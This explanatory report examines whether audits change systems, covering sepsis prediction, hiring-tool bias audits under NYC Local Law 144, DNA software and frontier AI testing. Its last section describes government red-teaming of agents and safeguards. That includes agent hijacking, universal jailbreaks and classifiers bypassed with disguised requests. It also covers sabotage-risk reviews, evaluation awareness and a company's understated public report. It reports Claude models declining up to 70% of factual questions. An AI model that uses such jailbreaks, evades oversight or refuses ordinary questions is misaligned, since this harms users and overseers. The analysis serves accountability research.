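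Epic then replaced the model, and the new version addressed several of the critics' complaints. Epic switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of infection and organ damage, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out in June, and that customers got it in August 2022. Epic had an interest in not appearing to give way, but if its account is true, the study can't have started the revision. The study may have changed what Epic did over the following year, or led hospitals to push harder for changes, but nobody outside Epic can check.

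The evidence that the new version is better is much stronger. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Both versions scored the same patients, but staff saw alerts only from the new one. The new version performed better at every site and on every measure. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When each version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

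One weakness of this design is that alerts can change what doctors do. A doctor who sees an alert may order a blood culture and antibiotics, and because the researchers used those orders to help identify sepsis, the alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. Sepsis rates didn't rise at the four health systems when the new model arrived, which suggests the effect was small. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, and they still found an AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3. It was 0.85 and 0.94 under two other official definitions, so a hospital manager could correctly quote quite different accuracies for the same software, depending on the definition used.

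Another caution is that these hospitals had all trained the new model on their own records first. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, tested it at three hospitals near Boston without that step. Using the highest score for each patient, as most studies do, they got an AUROC of 0.86. But staff see a stream of scores for each patient. When they judged each prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The fair comparison with Michigan's 0.63 is the 0.86, because the 0.62 measures something different.

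False alerts remain a problem even after local training. In the study by Wong and colleagues, hospitals would have had to look into 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. The test excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases because those patients became septic within an hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on the score without one. None of these studies measured whether fewer patients died.

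Although a single software repair can reach every user, each hospital has had to adopt this one itself, and many haven't. As of August 2025, three years after the improved version's release, 95 health care organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the version that Michigan had found inadequate.

Epic's claims have also become more accurate. The company reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for its new model, and independent researchers found much the same. When Patel and colleagues published their unflattering averages, an Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the studies mostly covered first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system test of the new one. Epic had disputed an outside test in 2021, so citing one in its defence was some progress in trustworthiness, whoever deserves the credit for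 the new model.

### Does repeated scoring keep companies honest?

Gender Shades and the Michigan study were single audits, so a company could expect the publicity to fade. Regularly published scores should work better, because everyone can see when a company's score falls. The longest-running example for large AI models is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which a team led from Stanford University scores companies such as Google and OpenAI out of 100. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other products.) A company earns a point for each item it discloses, such as what it pays the workers who label its data.

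Companies' transparency scores rose quickly at first, then fell. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that ten companies averaged 37 in October 2023, and that 14 companies averaged 58 on the same 100 indicators six months later. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average then fell to 40. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18.

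The fall is hard to interpret because the 2025 test was harder. The team added new indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several old ones stricter so that companies would get points only for useful information. It also scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time, but the newcomers can't explain the drop by themselves. If the nine returning companies had kept up the 2024 average of 58, they would have had 522 points between them, while all 13 companies, with an average of 40, had only about 520. The newcomers would have needed to score about zero. The returning companies must therefore have scored lower than before, either because they disclosed less or because the test got harder, and the averages alone can't separate the two.

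The scores of individual companies help a little. Harder questions should have lowered every company's score somewhat, but the ranking at the top also changed a lot. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes this to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and finds no incentive that works across the industry. That seems right, and it is discouraging for anyone who hoped annual publicity would provide one. Mistral's mark fell to less than a third of its earlier level despite two years of scoring. The index can't show whether companies would have been even more secretive without it, because there is no similar group of unscored companies to compare them with.

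These scores measure disclosure. A developer would gain points for honestly reporting a very high error rate, but none for halving that rate without disclosing it. A high score may help outsiders find faults and decide which companies to trust, but the rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025 don't show whether the models became more reliable.

### Which audits have consequences?

Three cases are too few to show how often public audits work. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), the broadest survey, covers 341 academic papers on AI auditing from 2018 to 2022, as well as audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultants. It found that audits usually led to little change, or none that anyone had recorded.

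Academics often don't seem to aim for change. Only 14% of the abstracts of academic product audits contained the word "accountability", while about a third mentioned bias in some form. Many of the prominent papers had co-authors at large technology companies examining their own employers' systems, and few of the papers made specific demands. Academic audits had the most visible effects when researchers publicly named a company and then reporters, activists or regulators took up the results. Birhane and colleagues give Gender Shades as an example.

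Journalists and campaigners got more results, including lawsuits, action by regulators and changes to the systems they had investigated. Government bodies could sometimes impose fines. Consultants usually work for the companies they examine, and the effects of their audits were mostly unclear or unstated. The law firms do similar work for different people. Luminos.Law works for companies and markets its services as confidential, so outsiders can't tell what its audits achieve. Foxglove, a non-profit that sides with people harmed by a system, has well-documented victories, such as getting the British government to stop using an algorithm that sorted visa applications.

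These results don't rank auditors by effectiveness. Birhane and colleagues chose well-known examples from outside academia, so they can't say what fraction of journalists' investigations have any effect. They also defined impact broadly, to include press coverage, court cases, new policies and decisions to scrap a system. A tally limited to systems that measurably improved would be much shorter. The visa algorithm that Foxglove challenged, for example, was withdrawn rather than made more accurate.

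Selective publication also makes audits look more effective than they are. Suppose that 10 of 100 audits lead to a repair, and that someone publishes a follow-up on 8 of those 10 but on only 2 of the other 90, because a repair makes a better story. Anyone who reads the 10 follow-ups will conclude that audits work 80% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common in research and probably affects AI auditing too. Gender Shades appears in nearly every discussion of whether audits work, partly because it is one of the few audits that anyone followed up.

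The evidence can also understate improvement, because companies can repair a fault without announcing it, especially if they would rather not admit it existed. Birhane and colleagues note that the effects of academic audits tend to appear gradually, well after publication. There could also be both successes and failures among confidential audits that the public never sees.

Raji and Buolamwini avoided one form of selection because they retested all three companies from the original audit and would have had to report any that hadn't improved. Other auditors could do the same with little extra effort. They could announce a retest date when they publish their first results, and include a few companies they don't plan to name. The next follow-up would then have the earlier measurements that were missing for Amazon and Kairos.

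## Do audits required by law change AI systems?

Researchers choose which products to audit in public, and they seldom audit the same product again. A law that requires yearly audits could fix both problems, because it covers companies that no researcher would have picked and produces a new measurement each year. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It has led to more than a hundred published audits, but no study has shown that it improved a hiring tool.

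### What the auditor calculates

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions. Every year they must hire an independent auditor to test the tool for bias, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool. The employer chooses the auditor, but according to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, the auditor can't have helped to build or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.

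The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. The auditor works out what share of applicants the tool selects from each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group. If the tool advances 400 of 1,000 men (40%) and 300 of 1,000 women (30%), the impact ratio for women is

0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For those, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

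US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring method puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't include it or any other limit. An employer can post a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool unchanged. Forgetting to post the ratio breaks the law, even if it is 0.98.

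The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose 35% of applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group. So a vendor could improve its ratios by making the tool less reliable, and the required calculations wouldn't show the drop in reliability.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe other gaps. The audits cover sex and race but not age, disability or pregnancy. They examine one tool in isolation, although a recruiter or a second tool may make the next cut. They also use the median score, which is a poor substitute for the employer's actual cut-off. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio at that cut-off is 5% ÷ 15% = 0.33.

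The law also leaves a lot to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify how auditors should get access to the tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

### Few employers have posted an audit

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision.

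In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the web pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and in total they obtained audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

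These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may not have used such a tool, some may have decided that theirs wasn't covered, and others may have posted the report where the researchers didn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may be different for shops and warehouses.

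Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The city keeps no central register, so the search took hundreds of hours and probably missed some reports.

An employer can have a sensible legal reason not to publish its audit. The city can fine it up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks keeping its audit secret carries a 1% chance of having to pay that full amount, the expected cost is about $5,500. If posting a ratio of 0.7 adds two percentage points to the chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case, the expected cost of posting is $40,000. Apart from the fine, these numbers are invented, but they show how an employer can save money by ignoring a duty to publish when the expected fine is small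 and the published figure helps people sue.

Some evidence suggests that employers think this way. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer the researchers' questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

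### What the published audits reveal

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger and later sample, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results look contradictory, but much of the difference comes from what each team counted. The 386 ratios came from 13 different reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, the chance that a report with 30 ratios contains at least one low ratio is

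1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%.

So an employer can truthfully say that nearly all its ratios were fine, even though half of all reports contain a warning sign. All the low ratios in the larger sample involved race, alone or combined with sex.

Auditors often got even this simple calculation wrong. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. This was mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

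The data behind the impact ratios may be a bigger problem. An employer may use an audit that pools data from several employers, so readers often can't tell how much of it came from the company that posted the report. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use "test data" instead. One audit produced its applicants' scores with a random number generator. Impact ratios can be calculated from such scores, but they can't show whether a hiring tool is biased. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

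Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. This happened in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference these applicants could make. Take a group with n known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and suppose that x applicants are missing their data. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be somewhere between

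s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

Suppose the tool selected 36 of 100 women and 40% of men, which gives an impact ratio of 36% ÷ 40% = 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate was 36 ÷ 150 = 24% and the ratio was 0.6. If the tool selected all 50, the women's rate was 86 ÷ 150 = 57% and the ratio was 1.43. Readers therefore can't tell from the reported 0.9 whether the tool treats women worse than men.

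Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure drops to 28% if the missing applicants were distributed across groups like the other applicants. Gerchick and colleagues claim only that these audits can't rule out that the tools were that unfair.

### The city's own checks

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This approach is poorly suited to hiring software because rejected applicants usually don't know whether the employer used a tool or was required to have it audited.

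In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the review, which covered the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

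If all 17 were genuine and included the one the city found, the department had caught about 6% of them. It hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training and complaint handling, and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

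Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new commissioner who has a record of aggressive enforcement and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. WilmerHale and DLA Piper both advise companies on how to comply, so they have some reason to emphasise the risk of being caught.

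Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits, but not necessarily better tools. In the earlier model, whether a repair pays depends on the developer losing money if the fault becomes known. Local Law 144 imposes fines for a missing report or notice, and a vendor can help its customers avoid those fines without changing the tool. Any penalty for discrimination has to come from other laws and agencies. The law's duties also fall on employers, who usually rent the software and can't retrain it.

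### Has any hiring tool changed?

Consecutive audits of the same tool are the best place to look for a change. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could match 13 of them with a report from 2024. Even for these 13, they couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios meant a change in the tool, because the reports generally didn't give version numbers and some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

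If the impact ratio for women rises from 0.75 to 0.90, the vendor may have retrained the tool. The ratio may also have risen because another employer joined the pool, more women with strong qualifications applied, or more applicants declined to state their sex. An auditor could check whether a change to the tool raised the ratio by running the old and new versions on the same applications, as researchers did with Epic's two sepsis models, but Local Law 144 doesn't require this test.

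Vendors may still have repaired their tools without saying so. But Wright and colleagues conclude that the way the law works makes it impossible to tell whether discrimination in hiring has gone up or down.

There is better evidence that some employers narrowed their use of the tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers also gave up the tools to avoid audits, and that employment lawyers and AI experts feared this could lead to more bias. They might be right, since recruiters have biases too and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions. But no one has compared applicants' results before and after employers gave up the tools,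 so it isn't clear whether the change helped or hurt applicants.

Some companies may also have learned more about their own systems. In interviews, auditors said that the law prompted clients to discuss how they managed AI and to document how their tools worked. One described clients going through something like the stages of grief when they saw their results, first claiming that they must have sent the wrong data. Many of the auditors also sell advice on managing AI, so they aren't neutral, but a company plausibly learns something when it has to gather its hiring data for the first time.

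### DNA software and audit washing

One response to New York's experience is to write a better standard for audits, but an auditor can satisfy a standard without achieving what its writers wanted. This has happened in audits of forensic laboratories, which already have a detailed standard.

American police laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software when a sample from a crime scene contains DNA from several people or is otherwise hard to read. A laboratory analyst enters the data from the sample and a suspect's DNA profile, along with an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the evidence:

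likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same data if an unknown person contributed instead.

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed, not that the suspect is 1,000 times as likely to be guilty. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, said in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

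The software's reliability depends on how many people contributed to the sample, how much DNA it contains, and whether one person left far more than another. A laboratory therefore has to test the software before using it in real cases, partly to find out which samples it can handle. Federal courts have excluded results when a sample was outside the range the laboratory had tested.

In 2020 a forensic science standards body published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared five published laboratory reports with the standard's aims. All five could reasonably count as compliant, but all fell short of those aims.

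The most serious gap was that none of the five reports set limits on use based on where the software fails. Under ASB 018, a laboratory is meant to find these failures and restrict use accordingly. If the software often gave misleading ratios for mixtures from four people, for example, the report should rule out using it on such mixtures. The five reports avoided describing errors as failures. They also concentrated on the software, although the analyst's choices affect the result, and left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims.

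Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the standard. It requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" matters, which they can do with little or no testing. It also leaves important terms undefined and treats the parts of an audit as separate tasks, so a laboratory can report an error in one part without drawing a conclusion from it in another.

This matters in court, where a judge may have to decide whether the software's output is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In one federal case, *United States v. Anderson*, the court treated the software's compliance with forensic standards as a reason to admit the evidence. A judge who assumes that a compliant laboratory has found the software's limits could be wrong about all five of these.

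Jin and colleagues warn that audits like these can lead to audit washing, which requires a weak audit, an inadequate system, and someone who thinks better of the system because of the audit. The five reports show that the audits were weak, but not that the software gave wrong answers in real cases. The laboratories may not have meant to mislead anyone, since following a vague standard in good faith can have the same result. But these audits still don't give a defendant enough information to find out whether the software was reliable for the sample in question.

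Hiring audits can create the same false confidence. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that used only test data, but its results appeared on a dashboard in reassuring green. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published report in which that auditor had failed anyone.

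Such claims are hard for job seekers to see through. Wright and colleagues' students often couldn't find the right documents, and only 31% of the records they thought might be bias audits actually were. The researchers had told them to record anything plausible, so this exaggerates how often they were fooled, but they had also had an hour's training, which job seekers usually wouldn't have. None of the real reports explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Job seekers also have only the employer's web page to go on, whereas a judge hears from lawyers who can challenge a weak audit.

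### Laws that require a response

The European Union's Digital Services Act addresses one weakness of New York's law, which doesn't require anyone to act on an audit. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that the largest online platforms and search engines have needed a yearly independent audit since 2024. Under Article 37 of the Act, the auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. For either of the last two, the auditor must also recommend changes. The platform then has a month to report what it has done about them, and must give reasons for rejecting any.

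This makes it harder to ignore a finding, and the next year's auditor can check whether the platform did what it promised. But a platform can follow a recommendation without becoming safer. If the auditor recommends a written policy on fraudulent advertisements, the platform can write one while users still see as much fraud as before. The number of recommendations adopted would therefore be weak evidence of improvement. It would be more useful to measure the share of advertisements that are fraudulent before and after the audit, and to compare the change with the change at platforms just too small for the law to cover.

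The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. In principle, this gives developers a much stronger reason to fix faults than New York's law does. But the five DNA reports show that if the requirements are vague, a developer can meet them without finding out where its system fails.

In Illinois, it has been a civil rights violation since 1 January 2026 for employers to use AI in employment decisions if this has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law also bans employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups and requires them to tell employees when they use AI for these decisions. In June 2026 the state was still drafting the rules for these notices. Connecticut has passed a broad AI law that also covers hiring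 tools.

New York requires employers to measure the difference between groups but doesn't limit it, while Illinois makes a discriminatory effect illegal. Employers in Illinois therefore have a reason to demand better tools from their vendors if someone can detect the discrimination, and a well-designed audit could help with that. The Illinois law is too recent for anyone to know whether employers are asking for better tools or have stopped using the tools altogether, as some did in New York.

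## What has changed after outside experts tested frontier models?

No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to undergo most of the outside tests described here. Rules on independent auditing are still taking shape in the United States, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that for now outside assessors have only the access that company policies allow. After outside testing, some developers have fixed the model or its safeguards, corrected what they said about the model, or changed their release plans, but it is often hard to tell whether they would have done so anyway.

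### Repaired safeguards

The best-documented repairs followed red-teaming by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of this work on 12 September 2025.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless, but it then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack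 worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI probably deserves credit for this repair. It found the flaws in a product that OpenAI had already released, so OpenAI's own checks had missed them. Finding them took experts in both conventional computer security and AI, because the attack needed a weakness of each kind. Someone else might have found the flaws later, but that person could have been a criminal.

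OpenAI gives the attack's success rate before the repair but not after it. If CAISI had tried the same attack 20 more times after the repair and failed every time, the true success rate could still have been as high as 14%. An attack that works 14% of the time fails 20 times in a row about once in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Those trials would also have tested only the attack that CAISI already knew.

AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. Starting in May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological misuse. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which get around a safeguard for a whole range of forbidden requests. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again, with meetings about once a week. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to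 some by changing how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining the classifiers that screen messages for harmful content.

AISI kept testing after the repairs, so this comes closer to a proper retest than most of the audits in earlier sections. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have spotted and banned a real attacker. However, this is OpenAI's summary of AISI's opinion, and it includes no measurements from before and after the repairs.

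Anthropic had CAISI and AISI attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the testers got past the classifiers with misleading context and disguised requests. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a design problem, so Anthropic rebuilt the safeguard's architecture, which is more valuable than a patch because it should also stop related attacks. But Anthropic doesn't say how long any repair took or report an independent retest, and it was still working on its response to another jailbreak at the time of publication.

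The two institutes add little evidence of their own. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mostly directs readers to the companies' posts. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits research by CAISI, which is part of NIST, with "concrete security improvements". So a government agency agrees that the testing led to repairs, but neither institute's statement includes data on how well the repairs work. The institutes also have some reason to describe the results favorably, since they depend on companies continuing to volunteer for testing.

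There is also no comparison group. OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, so nobody can say how much weaker they would have been without AISI. Some of AISI's discoveries also depended on help that real attackers don't get. For example, OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, and it says malicious users would have found some of the same failures much harder to reach. Fixing those failures is still worthwhile, but it probably prevents fewer real attacks than the number of reports suggests.

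The accounts also leave out how stronger safeguards affect ordinary users. A filter that blocked every biology question would be very hard to get around but useless to a biology student. Suppose an update cuts the share of attacks that succeed from 10% to 2% but raises the share of students' questions wrongly blocked from 1% to 6%. The update makes the safeguard harder to defeat but the product less reliable for students. Anyone judging it would need both numbers, and neither company's account gives them.

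### Are safeguards harder to defeat now?

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, roughly 40 times as long. They had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

This comparison is better evidence than the companies' accounts, because the measurements come from the people who attacked the safeguards. The true improvement may be larger than measured, since the later model faced more experienced attackers. But the comparison covers only two models, and AISI found that the strength of safeguards varied a lot between models and between types of harmful request. It also can't show that AISI's earlier testing caused the improvement. Developers had already been investing in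 protection against biological misuse, and some would presumably have made progress without AISI's help.

### Rivals as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. The Claude models made few false statements, partly because they answered so few questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong.

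A competitor has the skill to find faults and little reason to hide them, although it knows that its own models are being tested in return. The exercise gave both companies and the public new information, but whether it improved a model is much harder to show. OpenAI said that its next model, GPT-5, did better on several of the weaknesses, including misuse and excessive agreement with users. But GPT-5 came out on 7 August, within weeks of the tests, so OpenAI had probably done most of that work already.

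### Corrected claims

Some outside experts check a company's arguments about its models as well as the models themselves. The main example is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it free use of their models. METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR mostly verifies these claims indirectly, by judging whether the evidence, much of which Anthropic gathers, supports the conclusion.

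The first review, in October 2025, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but objected to parts of Anthropic's argument. For example, Anthropic had treated the fact that Opus 4 was easy to trick into breaking its rules as a sign that it was bad at complex tasks. METR thought this was very weak evidence, since an easily tricked model could still be a capable programmer.

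An earlier draft of METR's review of an Anthropic report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had gone. METR may have withdrawn some objections after hearing more, but it confirms that the published report dealt with many of the issues. Anthropic's own stress-testing team also reviewed the report and might have caught some of the problems, but METR's recommendation led Anthropic to tell readers about some evidence that it had shown METR but not published.

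In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehavior, and METR worried that evaluation awareness had made the results less informative. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence at release, so METR's agreement doesn't show that the original tests were good enough to justify releasing the model.

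Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR found the evidence inadequate because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The miscount may have mattered less than the small sample, although it sounds worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a company asks ten employees whether a model could do their job, and that nine say no and one leaves the question blank. If the company counts the blank as a no, the share of all employees who would say yes could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Leaving the blank out raises that limit only to 28%, whereas asking 100 people could lower it to 3% if none said yes. The miscount still suggests carelessness, especially since it favoured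 the company's conclusion.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. From Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed. This matters for later models because a company that reaches the right answer by a poor method could get the wrong answer when it uses the same method on a more capable model.

Anthropic revised its risk report in response to METR's criticism during the review, but METR still didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

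### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The next disagreement, which could have practical consequences, concerns the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez describes this threshold in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which Anthropic's AI makes two years of progress possible in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026, it said it didn't believe it had reached this point. Its *Risk Report* (2026) shows that it had updated the threshold since its previous risk report, so its February and August conclusions aren't directly comparable.

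METR reviewed two parts of the August report. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but removed nothing from it, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi sums up the reviewers' verdict as questioning the methods while agreeing that the risk was low, which could also describe the earlier reviews.

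METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, then published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public and private reports had also given different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its best estimate was just under 2. It considered a figure above 2 plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and, KSL reports, concluded that the public version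 "overall understates" the acceleration.

No one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how fast benchmark scores had risen since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the study's estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the low end, Anthropic would be making 18 months of progress in a year, and at the high end, almost three years' worth. Some of the speed-up may also have causes other than AI. These figures run to October, while the dispute is about July.

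Given so much uncertainty, "we can't tell" would have been a fairer public statement than "not yet". An early-warning threshold also loses much of its value if a company waits for certainty before acting. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the official review and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

METR added to what the public knew, but it didn't discover a danger that Anthropic had overlooked, since the doubt was already in the private report. The public's knowledge also remained incomplete, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders probably wouldn't have learned of the gap between the two versions without someone who had read both. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting a reviewer who might contradict it.

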